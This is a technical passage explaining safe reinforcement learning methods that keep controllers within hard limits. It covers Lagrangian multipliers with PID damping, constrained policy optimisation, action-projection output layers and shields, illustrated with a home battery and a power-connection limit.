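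A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can switch between behaviours faster than one that has to learn and unlearn them. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary Lagrangian method on the monitoring task, the multiplier for one region crossed 1 at around update 382,000, but the policy switched only at around update 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. With the multiplier as an input, the policy switched immediately. In a larger test, the robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

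The remedy does not solve the main problem for state-wise limits. An augmented battery controller in a real house would repeat the cycle in the table, drawing 13 kW in seven steps out of ten. This would comply with a cap on the energy drawn over a month but would trip a breaker that reacts within seconds.

Ding and colleagues make training settle on one policy by adding a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small quadratic term to the multiplier's. They prove that the last policy then converges to an optimal constrained one. A safety margin in the budget removes any remaining violation of the average constraint. However, among policies that average +2 kW, the bonus favours the most random one, which would exceed 2 kW in about 59% of steps.

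### Damping the oscillation

Most training moves the policy in small steps instead of solving for the best action in each round. Starting from a = 0 and λ = 0, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the battery's action passes 2 kW after four updates. The multiplier starts to rise only then. By the time it exceeds 1, at update 11, the action has reached 4.25 kW. The action falls back below 2 kW at update 19, but by then the multiplier is close to 2, so the action keeps falling to −0.25 kW. The cycle repeats every 28 updates and never dies out.

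Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and such a sum always reacts late. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_i × sum of past excesses + K_p × present excess + K_d × rate of change of the excess)

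With a proportional gain K_p of 1 and no derivative term, the battery's action peaks at 2.8 kW instead of 4.25 kW, then falls towards the 2 kW limit without oscillating. It comes within 0.1 kW of the limit at update 27 but stays slightly above it throughout the descent.

Published results differ on how much PID control helps in practice. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In its test of a simulated car driving to a goal, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded rose from 64 to 83.

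The gains K_p, K_i and K_d also need tuning, and values that work for one task may fail on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more adaptive technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that disturbs the cost, such as noise and policy changes, as one unknown quantity. A small filter called an observer estimates this quantity from recent costs, and the multiplier compensates for it.

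Their method also tightens the budget gradually. If training starts at a cost of 65 and the budget is 25, the method first adjusts the multiplier for a target of 65, then lowers the target smoothly towards 25, which prevents the violent early corrections. Compared with earlier Lagrangian methods, it cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. PID control is a special case of the method. The proof of stability requires an observer gain above a bound that depends on how strongly and how fast the disturbances can vary, so an engineer still has to estimate this variation before training. Because the falling target permits violations early in training, the method is unsuitable for learning on real equipment with a hard limit.

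### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier penalises a breach at the same rate in every state, although the limit's shadow price varies between states. The shadow price doubles when cheap electricity doubles the battery's reward, and falls to zero when demand is only 4 kW and the limit doesn't bind. A state-wise constraint therefore needs a separate multiplier for each state. Continuous quantities such as demand and voltage give infinitely many states, so researchers train a second neural network that takes the state and returns its multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* introduced such a network in 2021, but its training oscillated. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why networks make the oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier near an obstacle also raises it in safe places nearby,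 because the network generalises. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network can also lose the penalty it had learned there, although the danger remains.

They change the training in two ways. First, they add a quadratic penalty with weight ρ to the Lagrangian, so the policy responds to a violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up. On the battery, a quadratic penalty with ρ = 1 acts exactly like the proportional term that reduced the peak from 4.25 to 2.8 kW. Second, they compute the value that each multiplier should take next and fit the network to it:

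target for λ(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) is the discounted sum of the policy's breaches from state s onwards. Earlier methods moved the network's weights directly along a gradient, which distorts the resulting changes in the multipliers.

In eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method balanced return and cost better than seven other algorithms, with much steadier training. The learned multipliers around an obstacle rose as a simulated robot moved faster, because the robot needed more room to brake. High multipliers thus marked states from which a collision was becoming hard to avoid, well before any collision.

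The proof of convergence assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that the sum of breaches is convex. An occupancy-measure argument would normally replace these assumptions, but the paper acknowledges that this argument is difficult to extend to a separate constraint for each state. The experiments also relaxed the constraint to keep the policies from becoming too cautious, allowing F(s) to be as high as 0.1 instead of 0. This would permit a state from which the next step breaks the limit one time in ten.

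### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), usually shortened to CPO, does without a slowly changing multiplier. Each update solves a small constrained problem around the current policy:

maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Δ is the change in the network's weights, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost and c the current excess of the cost over the budget. The matrix H measures how much a change in the weights alters the probabilities of actions, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a neighbourhood called the *trust region*. This limit is necessary because the algorithm only has runs from the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that estimates from such runs have the right value and slope at the current policy but become unreliable further away.

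Suppose the battery's action has a standard deviation of 1 kW and δ is 0.02. The trust region then lets the mean action move by at most 0.2 kW per update. Under the constraint on average import, the mean rises in steps of 0.2 kW until the constraint stops it at 2 kW, and it stays there. It doesn't overshoot because the algorithm accounts for the constraint before each update.

Errors in the estimates can still push a policy over the budget. If the mean ends up at 2.5 kW, no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, and CPO switches to a recovery step. This step ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits:

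Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b

*ACPO* (2023) derives the step size by minimising the linear estimate of the cost within the trust region. For the battery, this step is −0.2 kW, so the mean falls from 2.5 kW to 2.3 and then 2.1, and an ordinary update then brings it to 2. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) uses the same step and argues that recovery should be easy, because small updates can't take a policy far from the permitted set.

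The theory behind CPO bounds how far a single update can exceed the budget. Following it strictly would require very small updates, especially with a discount factor close to 1, so the practical algorithm uses a larger trust region and satisfies the constraints only approximately. Even if the controller satisfied them exactly, they would limit only the average import, so import could still exceed the limit at individual time steps.

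### Training with a budget of zero

An engineer can express a hard limit by defining the cost as the excess over 10 kW and setting the budget to zero, but both kinds of method then have difficulty.

In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ changes by η(C − 0) at each update. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier rises after every breach and never falls. With a standard deviation of 1 kW, the best mean for a given multiplier is the one that makes the chance of a breach 1/λ. This mean is +0.72 kW for a multiplier of 10, −0.33 kW for 100 and −1.09 kW for 1,000. As long as the policy is random, breaches continue, so the multiplier keeps rising and the battery charges less and less. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the starting value, because a small multiplier permits unsafe behaviour and a large one can leave the controller permanently too cautious.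 The duality theorem does not help, because Slater's condition fails when no policy can have a cost below zero.

CPO has a different problem with a zero budget. Usually no zero-cost policy is within reach, so CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore the reward. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this may permanently keep the policy from most of the reward. A first choice leads either to a dead end or to a second choice, where one action is safe and rewarding and the other incurs a cost. The best policy goes on to the second choice and takes the safe action there. But the quickest way to lower the cost is to avoid the second choice, so the recovery steps never make the policy more likely to go there.

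Their alternative, SB-TRPO (published in December 2025 and since revised), requires less safety progress in each update. It first calculates how far the cost could fall within the trust region. The update must then achieve a fixed share β of that reduction, and can otherwise be chosen to raise the reward. With β = 1, the method reduces to CPO. For any β below 1, and a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the ideal version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward at that cost.

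In practice, the algorithm blends the best step for reward with the best step for safety. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the safety step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the cost must fall by 3, so the update combines five-sixths of the safety step with one-sixth of the reward step, which gives a reduction of 4 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 3.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the harder "level 2" version of the navigation tasks. Every algorithm had a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps, and β stayed at 0.75 throughout. They measured the share of runs without a breach, and a "safe reward" that counts any run with a breach as zero. The table gives the results for Car Circle, where a car drives along a circle without leaving a marked area, and for Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach targets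 among hazards.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: runs without a breach | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: runs without a breach | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| PPO with PID control | 91% | 0.96 | 81% | −1.8 |

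(TRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that limit how far one update can change the policy.)

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times the safe reward. On Point Goal, CPO was safer, but its reward was negative, so it largely failed to learn the task. SB-TRPO learned it, but 32% of its runs contained a breach. Its average cost was 18, which is within the customary budget of 25. CPO's weakness depends on the task. When a one-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, both algorithms avoided breaches completely and earned about the same reward.

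The directions of the updates help explain the results. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, as expected of an algorithm that is mostly in recovery. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60° to 70° to the gradient, so they still made some progress on the reward. With the limit loosened to a budget of 15, the other algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe.

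Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, also combine two directions, but they first remove the conflict between them. If the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the direction that lowers risk is (−0.6, 0.8), they partly oppose each other. Subtracting from each the part that opposes the other leaves (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and any mixture of these improves both reward and risk. They prove that every such update does so if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. In an emergency-braking test, their controller stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. The method needs a direction that improves both reward and risk, which a network with thousands of weights usually has. If the policy is a single number, as in the battery example, the two directions are exact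 opposites at the limit and the subtraction leaves nothing.

Wagner and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they compared was close to perfectly safe on the harder navigation tasks. They attribute this partly to rare costs and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards when the controller is in use.

### Staying within the constraint at every update

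The Lagrangian method can exceed the budget many times before it settles, if it settles at all. Mestres and colleagues use an update, the robust safe gradient flow, that is meant to keep every policy along the way within the constraint. It looks for the direction ξ closest to the reward gradient g that satisfies

α(C − d) + b·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

and then changes the weights by hξ, where h is the step size. (α and β are now settings of this method.) The term b·ξ is the rate at which the cost would rise. A policy far below its budget may raise the cost quickly, but as it approaches the budget the permitted rate shrinks to zero. The squared term adds a margin for the curvature that a linear estimate leaves out.

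For the battery with the average-import constraint, the reward gradient is 1. With α = β = 1, the mean rises at the full rate of 1 when it is 0, at 0.73 when it is 1 kW, at 0.18 when it is 1.8 kW and not at all at the 2 kW limit. With h = 0.5, the mean approaches the limit from below without crossing it. If the mean starts above the limit, at 2.3 kW, the rule requires it to fall at a rate of at least 0.37.

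The tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk without tilting too far, to squat with its base at least 0.4 m above the ground and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m. The drone learned to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The constrained policies broke the limits much less often than ordinary PPO and earned comparable rewards in walking and in the drone task. On squatting, the method was safer than CPO and performed better. It was also safer than PPO with a multiplier, which performed similarly. A fixed penalty did about as well if its weight was right for the task. The policies for squatting, crawling and the drone also worked on the real machines without further training.

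The guarantee that every update stays close to the constraint requires accurate estimates of the cost and its gradient. For estimates bounded by B, an error of at most ε and a failure chance of δ at each update, the number of runs N must satisfy

N ≥ 2B² × ln(4/δ) / ε²

With B = 1 and both ε and δ equal to 0.01, this comes to about 120,000 runs for a single update. If each run lasts ten seconds, as in the robot tests, that is two weeks of simulated operation. If the constraint allows a 1% chance of a breach, an error of 0.01 is as large as the tolerance.

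The chance of failure also adds up over the updates. At 1% per update, the bound on the total reaches 100% after 100 updates and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total at 1% over 1,000 updates requires δ = 0.00001, which raises the number of runs to about 258,000 per update. The increase is modest because the number of runs depends on δ only through a logarithm.

A second condition, for the gradient, is much more demanding because it grows with the number of weights, n:

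N ≥ 2nB² × ln(4n/δ) / ε²

Here B bounds each component of the gradient estimate. With B = 1 and a small network of 10,000 weights, the same accuracy requires about three billion runs per update. More data would not remove systematic errors in the estimates, and the standard techniques used in the robot tests introduce such errors without a tight bound on their size. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer runs than the theory requires and did not meet its conditions on the step size. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the low violation rates observed in the robot tests.

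## Output layers that keep every action within the limit

Constrained training lowers the chance of a breach, but on hard tasks even the best algorithms violated the limits in some runs. If the limit applies to the action itself, an engineer can guarantee compliance by adding a final layer that turns the network's raw output, u, into a permitted action. The network then can't produce a forbidden action, whatever its weights, even from the first update of training. Gradients still have to pass back through this layer during training, so the shape of its function affects how well the network learns.

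### Clipping

The simplest layer clips the raw output u to the limit. In the battery example, the action a can be at most 10 kW minus the demand. At 8 kW of demand, a = min(u, 2), so a raw output of 1 kW is unchanged and one of 5 kW becomes 2 kW. Random exploration also stays within the limit, provided the randomness is added before clipping.

The gradient for u is the gradient of the reward times the slope of the layer, which is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so at a raw output of 5 the gradient is zero. This does no harm while electricity is cheap, because +2 is the best lawful action anyway. Suppose the tariff then changes during training, and each kilowatt of charging costs 1. The best action is now −5, but a small change in u still leaves the action at +2, so training gets no signal to lower u. Updates from other states may happen to shift u, but this state does nothing to correct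 it. This loss of signal is called *gradient saturation*.

Randomness in the raw output helps only when its mean is near the limit. If the raw output has a standard deviation of 1 kW, the slope of the average action with respect to that mean equals the chance that the raw output falls below 2 kW. That chance is 16% when the mean is 3 kW, but only 0.13% when it is 5 kW.

### Projection onto several limits

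Suppose the house also has a car charger, and for now the charger and the battery can each draw between 0 and 5 kW. Together they may draw at most 2 kW. The reward is 2 for each kilowatt that goes to the car and 1 for each that goes to the battery. A network trained without the 2 kW limit outputs (5, 5), with the car first.

*Orthogonal projection* replaces the raw output with the nearest permitted action:

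a = the point in C that minimises |a − u|²

C is the set of permitted actions. The point in C nearest to (5, 5) is (1, 1), which earns 3. The best action in C gives all the power to the car and earns 4.

If the layer is present during training, the network can find that action. The reward's gradient is (2, 1). The projection removes the part at right angles to the limit, (1.5, 1.5), and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which moves power from the battery to the car. With a step size of 0.5, four updates take the action from (1, 1) to (2, 0). *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) also enforces the constraints during training, because adding the layer afterwards can make training unstable or the results worse.

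The projection removes the part of the gradient that would change the total, so learning saturates in that direction. If all charging became costly and the gradient turned to (−1, −1), the projection would remove all of it, and both devices would stay at the limit. Each additional active limit removes another direction. A raw output of (7, 3) projects to the corner (2, 0), where the limit on the total meets the battery's lower limit of zero, and no gradient passes back through the projection.

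### Rescaling along a ray

Another kind of layer starts from an *anchor*, a point safely inside the permitted set. It moves in a straight line from the anchor toward the raw output and stops at the limit. With an anchor of (0.5, 0.5), a raw output of (4, 2) becomes (1.2, 0.8), whereas orthogonal projection would give (2, 0). For linear limits, the calculation takes only a few multiplications and divisions. But every raw output further out on the same line, such as (7.5, 3.5), gives the same action, so the gradient along the line is zero.

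Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, remove this flat region. Their layer computes

p(u) = u₀ + r(|u − u₀|²) × (q(u) − u₀)

where u₀ is the anchor and q(u) is the point at which the ordinary ray method would stop (or u itself, if u is permitted). The factor r rises with distance from the anchor and approaches 1 without reaching it. One choice from the family they propose is r(ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ). For the battery alone, with the anchor at 0, a raw output of 5 gives ρ = 25 and r = 26/27, so the action is 1.93 kW.

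| Raw output | Clipped action (kW) | Slope | Soft-radial action (kW) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.93 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.98 | 0.004 |

After the tariff change, the clipped controller is stuck at a raw output of 5. With the soft-radial layer and a step size of 0.5, the raw output would fall back below 2 after about 100 updates. However, the action never quite reaches 2 kW with this layer. When electricity is cheap, moving from 1.93 kW to within 0.01 kW of the limit would take about 5,000 more updates, because the slope keeps shrinking.

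Schneider and Kuhn prove that the map is one-to-one and that a network with this layer can approximate any continuous function whose outputs are all permitted. They also prove that no choice of r guarantees fast convergence in general, because the gradient can be tiny far from the optimum.

In a portfolio test, a network divided money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each. The soft-radial layer reached a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN, an ordinary ray layer, and 0.44 for orthogonal projection. The soft-radial layer and RAYEN tied in a test that assigned ride-sharing cars to city zones. RAYEN did better in a third experiment, which is closer to the battery's situation because every optimum lay exactly on a limit. It missed 5.3% of the achievable improvement, compared with 6.4% for the soft-radial layer. A controller whose best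 action usually lies on the limit may therefore gain nothing from the soft-radial layer.

The soft-radial layer also changes outputs that were already permitted, as the first row of the table shows, so it works poorly when added to a network that has already been trained. When Schneider and Kuhn did this without retraining, the result was 24% worse than the optimum, compared with 18% for RAYEN. When each layer was present throughout training, the gap was 2.6% for soft-radial and 3.1% for RAYEN.

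### Many limits and curved limits

Many current layers build on two earlier designs. OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, puts a small optimisation problem inside the network and differentiates its solution. DC3, which Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, completes and then corrects the output. For example, if three sources must together supply exactly 8 kW, the network outputs the power for two and the layer calculates the third. The layer then takes small gradient steps that reduce any breach of the other limits while keeping the total at 8 kW.

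*Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar procedure in reinforcement learning. One of its three test problems is operating a power grid with battery storage. Where the equations are nonlinear, as in power flow, each correction follows a straight line and drifts off the curve the equations define, so Ding and colleagues keep the step size below 0.001.

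Πnet computes the orthogonal projection itself. It requires the set of permitted actions to be *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions contains only permitted actions. The set isn't convex for a heat pump that is either on or off, or for a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side but not through it. The layer adds auxiliary variables so that the permitted set becomes the overlap of a flat surface, defined by the equations, and a simpler set such as a box, defined by the inequalities. Projecting onto either one is easy, and the algorithm alternates between them until the two results agree. Another iteration would leave the final point unchanged, so the layer can compute the gradient by solving a system of linear equations instead of going back through every iteration.

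The layer's output satisfies linear equations exactly (up to rounding), but because the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations, it satisfies inequalities only to within a small tolerance. Grontas and colleagues tested it on problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. It typically solved one problem in 6 milliseconds and a batch of 1,024 in 0.28 seconds, while a conventional solver took 10 seconds and about three hours. DC3 was faster still, but it violated the constraints on these problems by too much for practical use. On small convex problems the conventional solver was faster than Πnet, taking about 2 milliseconds or less compared with 5.5. A home battery that solves one small problem a minute does not need Πnet's speed, but training a controller for a large network may involve millions of projections.

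For curved limits, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each limit with a straight-line approximation at the current output, take a step towards satisfying it, and repeat:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

Here r(y) lists the current violations, J contains the slopes of the limits and ε damps the step. Without damping, each step must run parallel to limits that the output already satisfies, which can stop the output from reaching the permitted set when the limits are curved.

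On the battery, with J = 1 and the paper's ε of 0.3, each iteration leaves 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the excess. A raw output of 5 kW falls to 2.69, then 2.16, 2.04 and 2.01 kW. Unlike the soft-radial layer, which approaches 2 kW from below, this layer approaches it from above, so it always exceeds the limit slightly. An engineer who needs strict compliance would have to set the layer's limit slightly lower, such as 1.98 kW.

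The proof that violations shrink to zero assumes that a permitted output exists and that the iteration can't get stuck at a forbidden one. In the paper's test, a network planned ten steps ahead for a wheeled robot steering around an obstacle. The problem had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer ran for 500 iterations. Over 100 starting positions, HardNet++'s plans were on average 1.4% worse than a solver's, compared with 14% for DC3 and 25% for a penalty method. Its largest breach of the obstacle constraint was 0.006, about a tenth of DC3's. However, HardNet++ missed the equations of motion by up to 0.058, while DC3 satisfied them exactly.

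| Layer | Limits it handles | Compliance | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-radial projection | Convex, mainly fixed sets | Exact, always strictly inside | Under 1 ms in the portfolio and ride-sharing tests |
| Πnet | Convex, may change with the input | Linear equations exact, inequalities within a tolerance | 6 ms with 1,000 variables |
| HardNet++ | Curved or straight, may change with the input | Within a tolerance | None given |

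The speeds were measured on different problems and machines. Schneider and Kuhn found orthogonal projection much slower than their layer, but they didn't compute the projection with Πnet's algorithm, so their result doesn't show how their layer compares with Πnet. Their layer also needs an anchor inside the permitted range. When demand rises from 8 to 12 kW, the battery's permitted range becomes −5 to −2, which no longer includes the old anchor of 0.

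### From permitted actions to safe states

A layer can exclude forbidden actions only if it can identify them. In the battery example, it relies on the latest reading of demand. If that reading is 8 kW, the layer allows charging at 2 kW. If someone then switches on a 2 kW kettle, the house draws 12 kW until the controller's next decision.

This problem is worse for limits on voltage, temperature or stored energy, because they apply to the next state. Ding and colleagues point out that such a limit can be converted into a limit on the action if the same action in the same state always has the same result. The layer then needs a model to predict that result. In robotics, even force and speed limits depend on the current state of the low-level motor controller. Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, therefore use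 that state to recalculate the set of permitted actions at every step.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the model from recorded data. They assume that the action changes the limited quantity c, such as a voltage, in proportion to its size:

next c ≈ c + g(s)·a

A neural network estimates the sensitivities g(s) for each state s. If C is now the upper limit on c, the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe has an exact formula:

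λ = max(0, (c + g·u − C) / (g·g)), a = u − λg

Suppose the voltage on a street is 1.08 pu and its limit is 1.10. A controller proposes raising the output of two batteries by 5 kW each, and each kilowatt raises the voltage by 0.004 pu at the first battery and 0.002 at the second. The predicted voltage is 1.11, 0.01 too high. Since g·g is 0.00002, λ is 500, and the layer subtracts 2 kW from the first battery and 1 kW from the second. The corrected increases of 3 and 4 kW bring the predicted voltage to exactly 1.10. If the first battery's true sensitivity is 0.005, the voltage will reach 1.103 and exceed the limit, even though the layer's calculation is correct.

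The formula also assumes that at most one limit is active. Suppose the car and the battery may together draw 2 kW, the car alone may draw at most 1 kW, and the raw output is (4, 2). The formula corrects only for the limit with the larger λ, which is the car's, and returns (1, 2), a total of 3 kW. The correct projection is (1, 1). Dalal and colleagues suggest treating several limits as one by modelling only the smallest margin, but they do not establish how well this works for more than a few limits.

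In simulations where an object had to stay within boundaries, they reported no violations during training and faster learning than without the layer. They first collected 1,000 runs of random actions per task to fit the model, and those runs ended whenever the object broke a limit. The reported result doesn't count violations in those runs. On real equipment, the data would have to come from the records of an existing controller. They also set the limits slightly inside the true boundaries, because a moving object can't stop in one step.

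Predicting only one step ahead doesn't ensure that a permitted action will exist later. To ensure that, the layer has to keep the system in states from which it can continue to stay within the limit. Daniel Tabas and Baosen Zhang did this for frequency control in power systems. They used a linear model and a bound on disturbances to calculate a set of states in advance. From each state in the set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance within the bound. At each step, the layer permits only actions that do this.

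Their layer, the *gauge map*, fits the network's output to this changing range. The network produces values between −1 and 1. An output 60% of the way from the centre to the edge of that interval becomes an action 60% of the way from the anchor to the limit. Suppose the house battery holds 3 kWh at 4 p.m. and needs 4 kWh by 5 p.m. to cover the evening peak. It must charge at 1 kW or more, and the connection allows at most 2 kW. With the anchor at 1.5 kW, an output of 0.6 means charging at 1.8 kW.

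The gauge map itself has no flat region, but the function that squeezes raw outputs into the range from −1 to 1 flattens at its ends. If that function is tanh, a common choice, and the permitted range is −5 to 2 kW around an anchor of 0, a raw output of 5 gives an action of 1.9998 kW and a slope of 0.0004. The action is closer to the limit than the soft-radial layer gets, but the slope is about 75 times smaller.

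*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) doesn't need the system's equations. It creates a buffer zone just inside the limit and forces the network to be affine there, meaning its output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. Networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU are already made of affine pieces, and adjusting each layer's bias puts the whole buffer within one piece. After training, the adjusted network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

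Suppose a battery cell must stay below 40 °C and the buffer runs from 38 to 40 °C. In the buffer, an affine model predicts the cell's rate of heating or cooling to within 0.1 °C per minute. The theorem requires the cell to actually cool by at least twice that error, 0.2 °C per minute, at each corner of the buffer (38 and 40 °C). The model therefore predicts cooling of at least 0.1 °C per minute at both corners and, because the policy is also affine, at every temperature in between. Since the prediction is off by at most 0.1 °C per minute, the cell never warms up inside the buffer and can't cross it.

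This means a condition at a few corners is enough to establish safety for infinitely many states, but the number of corners doubles with each added variable, typically reaching 1,024 with ten variables. The layer makes the condition easy to check, but training still has to find a policy that meets it. The guarantee also assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that the error bound is not too small. Bouvier and colleagues report that, on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, their method earned more reward and respected the constraint better than the methods they compared it with.

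POLICEd RL also requires the action to affect the limited quantity's rate of change directly, as heating does with temperature. The original method doesn't cover keeping a car away from a wall, because braking affects the car's distance from the wall only through its speed. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), the same researchers extend the method to such cases by using the buffer to slow the system before it reaches the limit. They tested the extension on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

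### When no action is permitted

At 16 kW of demand, the connection limit requires the battery to discharge at 6 kW or more, but it is rated for only 5 kW, so no action satisfies both limits. Clipping returns −5 or −6, depending on which limit the program applies last. The projection problem has no solution, and the convergence proof for Πnet doesn't apply. The soft-radial layer needs an anchor in the interior of the permitted set, and there is already no interior at 15 kW, where −5 is the only permitted action. The formula of Dalal and colleagues also assumes that a permitted action exists.

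The convergence theorem for HardNet++ covers this case. Under its assumptions, the iteration converges to the output with the smallest sum of squared violations. For the battery, this output is −5.5 kW, which breaks each limit by 0.5 kW. This is a poor compromise because the battery can't deliver 5.5 kW and the two limits shouldn't be weighted equally. An engineer can instead rank the limits so that the layer never exceeds the battery's rating and exceeds the connection limit by as little as possible. Here that means discharging the battery at full power.

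## Shields that correct unsafe actions

A *shield* sits between the controller and the equipment, outside the network, unlike an output layer. It checks each proposed action, usually with a model of the system, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a breach of a limit. It needs only the state and the proposed action, so it works with any learning algorithm, with a controller that has finished training, and even with one that acts at random.

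In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a component, called a shield, to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield blocks an action only if it could endanger safety, a property they call minimum interference.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and nobody draws water, the tank holds at most 99 litres after three seconds. From 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it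 at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve may open again. Checking only the current water level would be too late to prevent either problem.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 methods with hard guarantees and sorts them by how they change the action. In *masking*, the shield lists the safe actions and the network chooses among them. In *replacement*, the network can choose any action, and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action that need not resemble it, such as a fixed fallback or a random safe action. In *projection*, the shield replaces an unsafe choice with the nearest safe action, as a projection layer does inside the network.

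Suppose the battery controller has only four actions and demand is 8 kW. The table gives the probability of each action before and after the shield acts.

| Method | −5 kW | 0 kW | +2 kW | +5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Masking | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| Replacement, fallback of 0 kW | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Replacement, random safe action | 23.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 0 |
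| Projection | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions. Projection moves all the probability of unsafe actions to the edge of the safe range, so the learner tries that edge far more often than the interior. Random replacement spreads that probability evenly across the safe actions, which encourages exploration.

Masking is easy with a short list of actions but awkward with a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed scaling the network's full range linearly to the safe one, provided both have the same centre. For the battery, the full range of −5 to +5 kW is centred on 0, so the safe range would have to be −2 to +2 kW. The controller could then never discharge at more than 2 kW, although faster discharging breaks no limit.

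Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All the shielded controllers stayed safe throughout training, while unshielded ones still broke limits after their performance had levelled off. On the drone, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. In practice, small numerical errors could leave projection's optimisation problem without a solution. An action on the edge of the safe set also tends to leave few safe actions for the next step.

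They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable formulation of the constraints. That advice may not apply to the battery, because its best action while electricity is cheap is exactly at the limit, whereas a drone that has to hover gains little from flying near its limits. Projection turns +5 into +2, which earns 2, while a random safe action between −5 and +2 earns −1.5 on average.

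*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) compares projection with a simple rule-based fallback. It simulates a site with wind and solar power, a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and storage for heat and electricity. Scores are percentages of the performance an unshielded learner reached after training. At the start of training, the unshielded learner scored 35.5%, the learner with projection 77.8% and the learner with the fallback 94.6%. The learner with the fallback eventually reached 102.9%.

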